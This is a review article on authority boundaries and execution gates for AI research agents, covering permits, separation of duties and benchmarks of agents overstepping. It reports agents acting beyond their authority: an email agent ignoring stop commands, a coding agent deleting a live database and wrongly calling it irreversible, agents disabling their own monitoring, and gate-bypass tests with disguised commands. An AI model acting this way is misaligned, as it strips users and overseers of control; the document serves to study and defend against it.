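# Separating recommendation from execution in AI research agents: authority boundaries and verification gates

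## Recommending, authorising and executing: the basic distinctions

A research agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps of a research project using tools such as code, computing jobs or laboratory instruments. Some of its output is recommendation, a proposed action or conclusion that changes nothing until someone or something else acts on it. The rest is execution, which changes files, jobs, instruments, records or what other people are told. The authority boundary separates what an agent may do on its own from what someone or something else must decide.

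Take a small machine-learning study. A researcher asks an agent which of two training methods, A or B, produces the more accurate model. The plan has 24 runs: each method trains 12 times, each time with a different random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the data. A single run of B might beat a single run of A by luck, hence the repeats. Over a weekend the agent

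- reads papers on both methods,
- edits the analysis code that computes accuracy,
- submits training jobs to a cluster that several groups share,
- deletes files when its storage fills up, and
- reports a winner.

Only the reading changes nothing. An edit to the analysis code can alter all 24 results at once, jobs use machine time that other groups want, a deletion may be impossible to undo, and the report changes what the researcher does on Monday.

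### Ability, authority and evidence

An agent is able to delete a file if its account has write access to the folder, but it may do so only with permission from somebody entitled to give it. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, call capability and action authority "different variables". A model can be good enough to propose an excellent experiment without having permission to run it, while a laboratory robot can run a fixed protocol without choosing the question. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (2026), an assessment of data practice at the GlueX physics experiment, applies the distinction to everyday tools. An agent does not have scientific authority to use a script or command just because it exists or because everyone copies it. In that scheme, an agent could propose a correction to the data catalogue or request an approved processing job, but would have no authority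 to approve a calibration, publish a collaboration product or delete managed data.

Computing facilities already control who can do what through user accounts. Pegasus AI Studio, a web gateway for running large scientific computations on shared clusters, applies the same control to its agents (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026, *Pegasus AI Studio*). Every agent process runs under the user's own account and scheduler credential, so the agent has no privilege that the user lacks, and the facility can trace each job to a person. The agent could still use those privileges in ways the user did not intend. The researcher in the example may well be able to delete a colleague's saved models but never have meant the agent to do so. *Pegasus AI Studio* therefore treats authorisation as a further layer, because agents can start actions the user did not individually specify. Before an agent writes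 a file, runs a command or submits a workflow, the permission mechanism can show the user the proposed action and wait for a yes or no.

An agent can have permission to report a conclusion without having grounds for it. Suppose an agent is allowed to report its findings to a researcher, and it compares two methods over 12 runs each. Three of method B's runs break down in training, and the agent leaves them out. Method A averages 80% accuracy over its 12 runs and B averages 82% over the remaining nine, so the agent reports that B is better. If the three failed models score 10% each, B's average over all 12 runs is 64%, well below A's.

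*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar real case. The developers of a brain-imaging research platform tested it on a collaborator's hypothesis that schizophrenia patients differ from healthy controls more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over the scoring. It counted every statistically significant difference as support, including differences in the wrong direction, so nearly all the comparisons appeared to support the hypothesis. The platform's automated review did not flag the error. A human reviewer found it by reading the code and outputs, and after correction only half of the comparisons favoured the hypothesis. This is one incident, but the developers were reporting a failure of their own review layer, and nothing in their account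 suggests that the agent broke an access rule.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that agents across the field can often produce a research artefact before there is a reliable way to judge it. Code can be run and performance can be measured on a held-out test, but independent signals are most limited on whether a question is worth studying and whether a result is real.

Unsupported escalation means using a stronger power or making a stronger claim without the required approval or evidence. In the example, an agent with approval for 24 jobs escalates its power if it submits a further 12 runs of method B with better settings, or deletes someone's saved models to make room. It escalates its claim if it goes from "B's average was higher in the runs that finished" to "B is better", and again if it goes on to "B is better for models of this kind". Yang and colleagues hold that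 the required evidence should grow with the claim. A speculative idea can stay in an agent's memory with its uncertainty marked, but a claim used to direct substantial resources or change laboratory practice needs stronger and more independent tests.

The two kinds of overreach need different remedies. File permissions can stop an agent from deleting files but not from overstating a result. An unauthorised deletion can also hide an overstated result. If the agent deletes the logs of the three failed runs to free up space, it removes the evidence against its conclusion.

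### The path of one job request

Run 17 of the 24, for example, trains method B with its fifth seed. With every safeguard in place, the request for this run passes through seven stages.

1. **Proposal.** The agent writes out the exact job (code version, dataset, method, seed, machine, time limit), and nothing runs yet.
2. **Gate.** A component outside the agent compares the proposal with the rules and permits, holds or refuses it.
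3. **Approval.** A person, or a program with the authority to decide, says yes to this job, and the system issues a permit that covers this job only, works once and expires.
4. **Execution.** The cluster's scheduler runs the job that the permit describes.
5. **Receipt.** The system writes a tamper-evident record of what the agent proposed, who or what approved it, and what ran.
6. **Check.** A person or program that does not rely on the agent's account tests the result, for instance by recomputing the accuracy from the saved model.
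7. **Claim.** A statement about the result moves from draft to a status on which others may rely, at a strength that the checked evidence can bear.

Not every action needs all seven; reading a paper, for example, needs hardly any. Which actions are worth a person's time depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Much agent software has no such path. The model produces a tool call and the surrounding program runs it. In *Faramesh*, a design paper from the developer of one execution gate, Fatmi (2026) describes this as collapsing proposal and execution into a single step, and objects that "inference produces information, whereas execution produces consequences". The paper traces a request to send an email through such a gate. The gate reduces three differently formatted versions of the request to one standard form and computes a single fingerprint from it. It evaluates the request against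 a numbered version of the policy and returns "defer", meaning that a human must decide. It then adds the decision to a record in which each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before. The program that sends email rejects any attempt without a signed approval for the request's exact fingerprint.

Fatmi deliberately leaves out whether the action was a good idea, so this kind of gate covers the path only as far as the record. The later stages are less settled. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) reviews agent frameworks and related research and finds "the handoff between acting and accepting" often underspecified. A system may include a critic or judge whose authority is unclear. If a second model points out that three of B's runs are missing, its comment has no effect if the agent can publish anyway. Checking each job separately is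 not enough either. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) points out that a completed task can be part of an inadmissible study. Even if run 17 passes every test, the comparison can fail because nobody checked that all 24 planned runs had finished.

### Older ideas behind the design

Most of these distinctions predate language models by decades. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, including how much of the control to leave to the computer. Their work introduced a ten-level scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, and by level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it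 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes within a set time. At level 10 it acts without regard to the human.

On this scale, recommendation ends at level 4. The next two levels can both be described as human oversight, but level 5 requires the researcher to approve each job before it runs, while level 6 lets jobs start at a set time unless the researcher objects, even if the researcher is asleep. Parasuraman and colleagues ask which functions to automate and how far, so an agent can have different levels for different tasks. It could read papers freely, submit jobs only with approval and suggest deletions without carrying them out.

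Levels on a scale still have to be enforced. An earlier paper, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), addresses enforcement with eight design principles for machines that many people share. Least privilege means that every program and user works with the smallest set of permissions the job needs. For the agent, that might be read access to the dataset and write access to one folder, so that it could delete nothing outside that folder. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. A gate on the job-submission tool achieves little if the agent can start the same job from a command line. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, as an "always allow" button does, because the authority may have changed since.

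They also wanted the default to be no access, and their reason still applies to agents. A mistake in a rule that grants permission usually causes a refusal that somebody complains about, but a mistake in a rule that forbids something lets the action through, and normal use may never reveal it.

Separation of duty came into computer security from bookkeeping. Comparing commercial and military security policies in 1987, David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses worry less about secrecy than about fraud and error in their records. Businesses guard against both by splitting a transaction among several people: one authorises a purchase, another records that the goods arrived, and a third authorises payment. A false payment then requires collusion. Yang and colleagues describe the research equivalent of one clerk doing all three jobs, in which a single model produces the code, chooses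 how to measure success, sets its own test and reads the outcome. Using several AI reviewers can still leave a problem similar to collusion, because two reviewers built on the same model may make the same mistake, in which case counting them as two checks overstates the protection.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated users' code into a form the machine could run, had a licence to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler's licence covered that directory, the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

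The operating system had checked the access, as complete mediation requires, but the company still lost its billing data. Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters" because it drew authority from both its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy proposed using capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and grant access to it, so that users can pass on only the access they have. The permit in the seven-stage path similarly identifies one job and authorises it in the same record.

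An agent running on a researcher's account is in much the same position as the compiler. Suppose the agent downloads the published code for method B, and the setup notes say to empty the results folder first. If the agent obeys, it uses the researcher's authority to carry out a stranger's instruction, and the file system allows the deletion. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, predicts that agents will multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities as the solution. The post argues by analogy, though the analogy is close.

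### Authority in ordinary sentences

In the older designs, authority has a definite form. An access list either contains a name or doesn't, and Hardy's compiler at least received the user's file name in a slot reserved for it. A language-model agent gets its instructions as prose, such as "Clean up the run folder before you start", "Use whatever compute you need" or "Make sure B gets a fair test". "Clean up" could mean compress, move or delete. A fair test of B might include repeating its three failed runs, but repeating only B's failures would be unfair to A. Even a reply of "go ahead" to the proposal for run 17 might cover one job or the whole batch.

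The model receives the researcher's request, the laboratory's rules, a paper's methods section and a comment in downloaded code in the same stream of text. The wording does not reliably show which of these came from someone authorised to give instructions.

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, describes how a coding assistant working from a prose requirements document fills each unstated point with its own default, which nobody reviews until one of these defaults fails. Song would instead have the agent clarify when the request is ambiguous, abstain when the evidence it needs is missing, and escalate the decision when it belongs to an accountable person. For example, if a lookup of a folder's owner times out, the agent still does not know whether the folder has an owner. Song also enforces authority outside the model, so that a misreading cannot widen the agent's permissions. The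 paper offers a method with worked examples but no controlled experiment, so it does not measure how much the method would reduce misreadings.

When enforcement moves outside the model, someone still has to translate requests into specific actions. "Clean up the run folder" has to become a list of files before a gate can check it, and if the agent writes the list, the approver sees the agent's interpretation of the request. The gate can confirm that the system deletes exactly the files on the list, but not that those are the files the researcher meant. For that reason, Yang and colleagues want the approval screen to show the exact action, with its risks and alternatives, instead of a polished summary. A researcher who reads 40 file names might spot the colleague's models among them.

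## How often agents act beyond what they were asked to do

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment and safety research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to check her email inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent started deleting emails anyway. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept issuing commands to clear out old messages. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Willison (2026) reproduces her account with a screenshot of the conversation.

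Yue had explicitly asked for recommendations, and the same approach had worked on a small test inbox. She says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The instruction not to act was lost in that process. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Yue as calling it a "rookie mistake". The restriction existed only as text in the conversation, and nothing else prevented the agent from using the delete command. Losing the instruction does not explain why the agent ignored three messages telling it to stop.

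One inbox cannot show how common this is. Several groups tried to measure it in 2026, with simulated tasks and with users' own reports.

### Asking for advice and getting action

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) reports the closest test of whether agents act when asked only for advice. The study cut off 100 real coding sessions from a public dataset partway through. An AI model then played the user, asking only "how" and "why" questions, such as why a piece of code was slow, and never requesting a change. GPT-5.6 Terra still changed files in 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. In one session, the simulated user asked how feasible a change would be, and the agent replied that it was fully feasible and that it had already made the change.

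These counts include trivial edits. A person who checked ten of the sessions disagreed with the AI judge on three, and in all three the agent had changed only comments or documentation. The share of sessions in which an agent changed working code is therefore lower, though ten sessions are too few to estimate by how much.

The agents had to infer that they should leave the files alone, because the simulated user never said so. An explicit prohibition works better. In a separate test in the same study, two of the three models never broke a written project rule against changing protected files, but the third did in some sessions.

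*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents overstep when the user does and doesn't state what they are allowed to do. Each of its 76 tasks had two versions, identical except that only one included this statement. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder in which one file looks like rubbish but is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. When the coding product Claude Code ran the model GLM-4.6, it never overstepped with the statement, but the rate was 17.1% without it. For two other models, the rate rose from 3.9% with the statement to 15.8% and 21.1% without it.

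The effect of stating the scope shrank to 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6 in a larger set of 500 tasks, in which Qu and colleagues varied the wording, the files and three other features together. They had picked the original 76 tasks by hand and treat the larger effect on those tasks as an upper bound. Stating the scope seems to help, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the task.

The software around the model made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of tasks inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. The products differ in other ways too, so the pause may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a reason to look at enforcement outside the model, which the next section covers.

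### AuthorizationBench

The broadest of these tests is AuthorizationBench, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and wrote an "authorization contract" for each. A contract has three parts:

- the **instruction**, which is the user's request in ordinary language,
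- the **completion criteria**, at least one of which the agent must meet to finish the task, and
- the **out-of-authorization actions**, which the request does not cover.

In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why some code will not compile and to consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account. Zhang and colleagues judge completion and overstepping separately, so this agent both completed the task and overstepped. A single listed action anywhere in the run counts as an overstep. In the weekend comparison of methods A and B, an agent that deleted a colleague's models and then reported the correct averages would also pass on completion and fail on authorization.

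Zhang and colleagues made 242 more tasks from the 44 originals by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure on the agent. They ran all 286 in a simulated environment that does not block the forbidden action. Every task has a permitted way to finish, and no text the agent sees names the action it should avoid. The agent can ask a simulated user questions, and the user refuses improper proposals but never volunteers a warning.

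Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, ran every task in three harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and return the results), for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. Rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Among runs in which the agent finished its task, the rate was 19.1%, so task completion is almost useless for judging whether an agent stayed within its authority.

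An AI model judged the runs, and a person who labelled 100 of them agreed with it on 97. In one of the three disagreements, the AI agent had been asked to send a booking agent some performance dates, and it added the venue, the ticket tier and a short memo. The person thought this went beyond the request, but the AI judge did not.

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from cases in which agents had already gone wrong, and 118 of the 286 contain malicious text. Their rate therefore applies to tasks with a known temptation to overstep, and is not enough to support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. The rate could also be too low, since an agent can overstep in ways that the contract does not list.

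The comparisons within the benchmark are more reliable because the tasks are similar on both sides. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the condition made no difference.

| Condition | Overstepped | Compared with | Overstepped | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% | High reasoning effort | 19.1% | 0.77 |
| Overstep causes direct harm | 17.9% | No direct harm | 20.8% | 0.12 |
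| Benign pressure | 23.5% | Malicious instructions | 17.6% | 0.002 |
| Agent asked the user before finishing | 14.0% | Agent did not ask | 21.6% | below 0.001 |

More reasoning made no difference overall, but its effect differed by model. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less (13.9%, against 17.0% at low effort) and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more (19.6%, against 16.2%).

Zhang and colleagues compared agents on 91 pairs of tasks that differ in whether the forbidden action would cause a direct safety or privacy harm, such as losing important files. The agents showed little sign of holding back when the action would cause such harm. The gap is significant if every run is counted separately, but 24 runs of the same scenario are not independent, and the gap is no longer significant when each pair counts once.

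Agents overstepped more often under benign pressure than under malicious instructions, with all four models and in all three harnesses. Benign pressure comes from ordinary work, such as a vague request, an outdated instruction, or an approved route that takes more steps than a shortcut. Malicious instructions are text planted where the agent will come across it, containing either a command to take the forbidden action or a forged approval for it. Developers have worked for years on resistance to planted commands, which may be part of the reason for the difference. A defence built only to catch attackers would miss many of the cases that arise under benign pressure. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes a case from real use, in which OpenAI's agents on internal coding tasks read routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

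### Does asking the user prevent overstepping?

Agents that asked the user overstepped less often than agents that did not. The gap persists after adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, with the odds of overstepping about 40% lower in runs where the agent asked. This does not establish that asking prevents overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask. A fairly obvious boundary could make an agent both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep, even if asking had no effect, and the adjustment does not cover how obvious the boundary was in each task.

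In 214 (68.4%) of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked the user something, the agent asked only after its first overstep, too late to prevent it. Counting these 214 runs as ones where the agent did not ask would widen the gap, but it would be unfair because an agent that oversteps at its second step has had almost no chance to ask first.

An experiment could settle this by making agents ask the user at random points, or before a random half of risky actions, and comparing the results. It would also need real people, because the simulated user always replies, never changes its mind and never tires of being asked. The section on approval covers how well people approve requests in practice.

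### Authorization drift

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, look at how agents widen their own authority over a series of steps when nobody is attacking them. They write the authority boundary as B = (D, T, S, H), for data, tools, scope and time. In the weekend study, an agent would cross the four parts of the boundary if it

- read a colleague's unpublished results for comparison (data),
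- used an administrator's command to move its jobs up the queue (tools),
- added a third training method that nobody had asked about (scope), or
- kept submitting jobs after the comparison was finished (time).

A run counts as drift if even one of the agent's actions matches a list of violations for that task. The benchmark has 648 tasks in seven domains, each with a tempting shortcut and a permitted route that takes more work. Usually, a remark in the data that a tool returns makes the improper shortcut seem like the natural next step without telling the agent to take it. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email has all it needs in the contact record but also searches a manager's mailbox for background.

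Across 13 models and 25,207 runs, the drift rate ranged from 2.9% for Llama 4 Maverick to 60.5% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The upper part of that range is far above AuthorizationBench's highest rate of 26.6%, partly because Cao and colleagues selected for tasks that produced drift. They tried each candidate task eight times and normally kept it only if at least two attempts drifted. They call the result a stress test and say it does not estimate how often drift happens in ordinary use.

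The models that completed more tasks also drifted more. Those that completed at least 90% of tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of runs, while Llama 4 Maverick completed only 27% and so had few chances to overstep. AuthorizationBench found no link between completion and overstepping, but most of its configurations completed more than 90% of tasks, which left little variation to compare.

Drift was usually avoidable, since at least one run across eight models succeeded without a violation in 86% of the tasks examined. However, a person who audited 20 tasks found the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them, so some of the measured drift may come from tasks that were hard to finish without a violation.

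Retrying a task does little to prevent drift. For the three models that drifted most, a task that led to drift once did so in about 83% to 86% of repeated attempts. Using separate components for planning and execution cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's drift rate from 61% to 8%, but the share of its drift-free runs that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

Excessive data collection was the most common kind of drift for nearly every model. It tended to come early in a run, while expansion of scope and time came later. Agents drifted in 32.1% of runs in the "Data & Research" domain, which is the closest to scientific work. That was the lowest rate of the seven domains, and the highest was 49.5%, for office productivity. However, each domain's tasks offer different opportunities to drift, so the ranking may reflect the tasks as much as the agents.

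### What users report

Benchmarks contain only the failures that their designers thought to include. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, started instead from 163,487 posts about AI agents in eight communities on Reddit, the discussion site. With the help of a language model they found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user had not expected, and sorted them into 23 categories. Three of these concern the line between recommending and acting:

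- In a **role boundary violation** (0.8% of the descriptions), the agent acts outside the role it was given. One user wanted an agent to stay in an advisory role, and it began rewriting the document.
- **Under-escalation** (4.2%) means taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking first.
- **Over-escalation** (1.2%) means stopping to ask when the agent should have gone ahead.

A broader category, work outside the scope of the task, accounts for another 7.5%.

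All these percentages are shares of reported failures, so they do not show how often agents overstep per task; nobody knows how many tasks went well. People are also more likely to post about a deleted database than an unnecessary question, so the figures cannot establish that asking too little is more common than asking too much. Most of the communities are about coding or running language models. The classifier also missed roughly a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample.

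Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users written scenarios and asked whether the same thing had happened to them. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had essentially no correlation with how many participants had experienced it. The survey is limited because only 14 to 17 people rated each category and because it relies on people noticing failures. Participants expected the more serious failures, including under-escalation, to be harder to notice.

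Mittal and colleagues asked participants what they would change after a failure. Those who had experienced one most often said they would rewrite the instructions, while those who had only imagined it were more inclined to restrict the agent's permissions. Rewriting instructions is quick, and evidence from Qu and colleagues suggests it can help, but it would not have saved Yue's emails because her instruction was already clear.

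### Conditions the tests do not cover

AuthorizationBench deliberately lets agents take forbidden actions in order to measure what they do when nothing stops them. In a real laboratory, file permissions or an approval step would block some of these actions, so 19.2% is not a forecast for a system with such controls.

None of the benchmark's ten domains is laboratory research. The education domain includes academic research data and the software domain includes code and infrastructure, but Zhang and colleagues did not set out to test agents that operate instruments or run experiments. Laboratory mistakes, such as using up the last of a sample, can be harder to reverse than a wrong hotel booking, which an agent can often cancel.

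The runs are also limited to five minutes and 35 turns. An agent left alone for a weekend has far more opportunities to overstep and to lose track of an early instruction, as Yue's agent did once the inbox was large enough.

These benchmarks test for forbidden actions but mostly not for unsupported conclusions, such as calling method B the winner after leaving out its three failed runs.

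## The execution gate: how a proposal becomes an action

The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* illustrates the need for an execution gate with a case from July 2025. On the ninth day of a project, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database, although its user had repeatedly told it to freeze the code. The deletion removed records on about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. The agent reported that the deletion was irreversible, but a restore worked. The causes the lecture lists include a freeze that existed only as an instruction and a single credential that gave access to both the test and live databases.

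With a gate in place, the agent no longer holds that credential. It sends a request, and the gate decides whether to permit it. A separate program, the executor, holds the credential and runs only what the gate has permitted.

### One job request, step by step

The request must consist of named fields, because a program cannot reliably check a phrase like "start the next one" against a rule. For run 17 in the comparison of methods A and B, the fields would specify the operation (submit a job), the study, the method, the seed, the time limit, and the exact versions of the code and data. A gate and executor for this study could work as follows.

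```
decide(request):
    action = request in standard form
    REFUSE if a field is missing or unknown
    REFUSE if this agent may not do this operation     # identity
    REFUSE if the study plan does not list this run    # scope
    REFUSE if jobs_used >= 24                          # budget
    REFUSE if code, data or storage are not as planned # current state
    REFUSE if any check above cannot finish            # fail closed
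    HOLD   if the policy requires approval, until someone decides
    PERMIT: sign (hash of action, expiry time, one-time number)

execute(action, permit):
    stop unless the gate's signature is genuine
    stop unless hash(action) equals the hash in the permit
    stop unless the current state is still as planned
    in one indivisible step:
        stop unless the permit is unexpired and unused
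        stop unless jobs_used < 24
        mark the permit as used and add 1 to jobs_used
    submit the job with the executor's credentials
```

Suppose 16 jobs have run when the agent proposes run 17. The proposal passes the gate's checks: the agent may submit jobs for this researcher, the plan lists method B with its fifth seed, eight jobs remain, and the code and data match. The policy also requires approval for each job, so the gate holds the request until the researcher approves it, then issues a permit. The executor repeats the checks whose results could have changed, raises the count to 17 and submits the job. If the agent instead proposes another 12 runs of B with better settings, the gate rejects the request because the plan does not list them.

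The executor has to check and update the budget in one step. Otherwise, two requests could both pass the check when only one job is left. In *ZeroGate*, which presents a design and prototype for such a gate, Wang (2026) had eight processes with separate valid permits compete for a budget of three, and exactly three got through.

A gate that fails closed refuses an action when a check cannot finish. In Song's example of an agent that approves product reviews, the gate sends a review to a pending queue whenever the policy service is down. Song also has the system label each piece of required evidence as found, empty, failed or out of date, so the gate can detect a failed lookup.

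A refusal is more useful if it comes with a reason. Under the *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, a request stays a draft unless the rules currently allow automatic execution. The server returns the draft with a fixed code for the reason, so the agent can tell an expired permission from a forbidden action.

### Binding a permit to one exact action

In the UT Austin lecture's example code, an approval contains a hash of the approved action (a short fingerprint computed from its data), the approver's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes away and a random number that works only once. The executor computes the hash again from the action it is about to run and stops if the two hashes differ. If the agent changes the seed in the request from 5 to 6, for example, the hash will be completely different and the executor will stop.

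Wang tested what each of these checks contributes by removing them one at a time. The test used invented requests for payments, emails, software deployments and file storage. The gate should have refused 1,360 of them, and with every check in place it did. Without the comparison between permit and action, it allowed 140 of the 1,360, and without the checks that policy and state were still current, it allowed 240. A much simpler gate that checked only whether the operation type and target were on a permitted list allowed 1,300. Wang wrote both the requests and the rules, and the 1,360 are variations on 68 scenarios, so these counts show which mistakes each check catches but are little evidence of how often such mistakes occur.

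The hash protects only what goes into it. If the request for run 17 names a training script but leaves out the script's contents, the agent can rewrite the script after the researcher approves, and the request will still match its permit. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found this flaw by testing a working system whose first version checked the hash of the request but ignored the file it named. Jing tested seven ways of altering an action after approval, and two of them deleted a planted decoy file. Once the executor also computed the hash of the file just before running it, none of the seven ran.

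Converting a request to a standard form can also remove differences that matter. In Fatmi's email example, one version of the request has a trailing space in the message and an empty extra field, and the gate drops both before computing the hash. This is harmless in an email, but in some programming languages a space can change what the code does. Wang warns that no standard form can reveal every hidden effect of a command. For anything that will run as code, hashing the exact file is safer.

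### When the world changes after the check

A permit can match the action exactly and still be out of date. In the UT Austin lecture's example, an agent has approval to publish a make-up quiz on the condition that nobody has attempted it yet. If an attempt appears in the meantime, the executor should stop and prepare a new request. In the weekend study, the researcher might approve deleting old model files that nobody is using, and ten minutes later a colleague might start a job that reads them.

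Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, identifies *Mind the Gap* as the first dedicated study of the problem in language-model agents. *Mind the Gap* tested agents on 66 tasks. Combining rewritten prompts, state monitoring and merged tools reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. This modest improvement came from different defences than a permit with a final recheck.

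*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) sets a stricter rule, under which an action runs only if no other action has run since the system read the state on which the permission depends. The design assumes that the state does not change between the end of one operation and the start of the next. In practice this gap lasts microseconds, but on a shared cluster other people's jobs could still change the state during it.

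Even the recheck can contain the same flaw. ZeroGate's executor has to wait its turn to write to a database, and an early version read the clock before the wait instead of after it, so a permit could expire in the queue and still work. Wang found the mistake in a test, corrected it and repeated the experiments. ZeroGate still has a harder problem, because it compares the permit with its own stored copy of the policy. If somebody withdraws the agent's permission elsewhere and the copy does not update, the permit will match the copy even though both are out of date.

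### Why a permit should work only once

*CreepScope* (2026) includes a small test of what happens when permission outlasts the step that needed it. An agent had to send one message, and planted text then told it to send another. The agent tried to send the second message in all 12 runs. Under three policies that let the permission persist, the message went through in all nine runs. A fourth policy, which granted permission for one step, blocked it in all three runs. The repeated runs were identical in outline, so the test demonstrates a single case.

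A single-use permit can be used up even when the action fails. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such rules, a failed tool call still uses up both the permit and its share of the quota. ZeroGate behaves similarly. If the system crashes after the executor marks the permit as used but before it submits the job, the permit can't be used again, even though nothing has run. This restriction matters because after a lost connection the executor may be unable to tell whether the cluster received the job. Accepting the permit again could start run 17 twice, so someone has to check the cluster first.

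A gate can also wrongly discard an intentional repeat. Fatmi's gate treats requests with the same hash as duplicates, and when it received a million copies of one request, it never executed it twice. A researcher who repeats a run with the same seed to check that the result is reproducible would need to put a run number in the request so that the gate doesn't discard it.

### How long exact approval takes

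Wang measured the delay with 4,800 file uploads to Microsoft's Azure cloud service. For half of them, the system requested a permit when it was ready to upload, and for the other half it prepared a batch of permits first. The table gives the 95th-percentile time for the last step before the upload and the average time for the whole process.

| Simultaneous workers | Last step, permit on demand | Last step, permit prepared | Whole process, on demand | Whole process, prepared |
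|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 11 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45 ms | 10 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334 ms | 10 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

Preparing permits in advance shortened the last step by 55% to 97%, but the whole process took longer because each permit waited for the rest of its batch. Preparation therefore helps only when the action is known in advance and the waiting time would have passed anyway. A 24-run study with a fixed plan meets the first condition. But preparing all 24 permits on Friday would leave two days in which the code or data could change, or the researcher could change their mind, and it would be impossible if permits expired after 15 minutes.

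An automated policy issued the permits in this experiment, so the times don't include time for a human to decide. A third of a second is irrelevant for training jobs that last hours, but it could matter for an agent that makes thousands of small tool calls.

### Where to put the check

A laboratory could record the agent's actions and review them afterwards, build checks into each tool or into the protocol that carries messages between agents and tools, or send every action through one mandatory boundary. Fatmi compares these options.

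| Where the check sits | Agent cannot go around it | Same request always gets same answer | Decision can be replayed later | Fails closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging afterwards | no | no | no | no |
| Inside each tool | partly | partly | no | partly |
| In the message protocol | partly | partly | no | partly |
| One mandatory boundary | yes | yes | yes | yes |

These ratings come from an analysis by Fatmi, who develops Faramesh, the product in the last row. The reasoning about logs is hard to dispute, since the researcher reads the log on Monday, after the colleague's models have been deleted. Checks inside tools can prevent the deletion, but each tool then has its own version of the rules.

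Fatmi tested Faramesh's boundary on one developer's computer. All 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed, as did all 10,000 attempts to reuse an old approval for a new request. The gate typically took about 2 milliseconds to decide, and under 10 milliseconds in 95% of cases. Fatmi also reports that 99.93% of attempts in normal operation were covered, which is hard to reconcile with the failure of every bypass attempt, because an uncovered attempt is one that ran without a valid approval. Fatmi attributes the remaining 0.07% to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced on purpose, but by that definition some of them ran.

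A single boundary also has to recognise a dangerous action from its description, and Jing's measurements show how often that goes wrong.

### Separation of duties, measured

Jing divides the work among four roles. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate decides whether to allow it. An executor with the necessary privileges rechecks the approval before running the action, and an auditor reviews the record on a schedule. Actions can reach the gate as ordinary command text or as structured requests with fixed fields. The study assumes the agent is hostile and can disguise commands, alter files after approval and reuse old approvals, but cannot tamper with the gate, its policy or the record.

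The benchmark has 313 cases:

- 54 legitimate tasks,
- 74 openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files,
- 122 attempts to slip a forbidden operation past the gate in disguise,
- 31 cases of altered, forged or reused approvals, and
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file.

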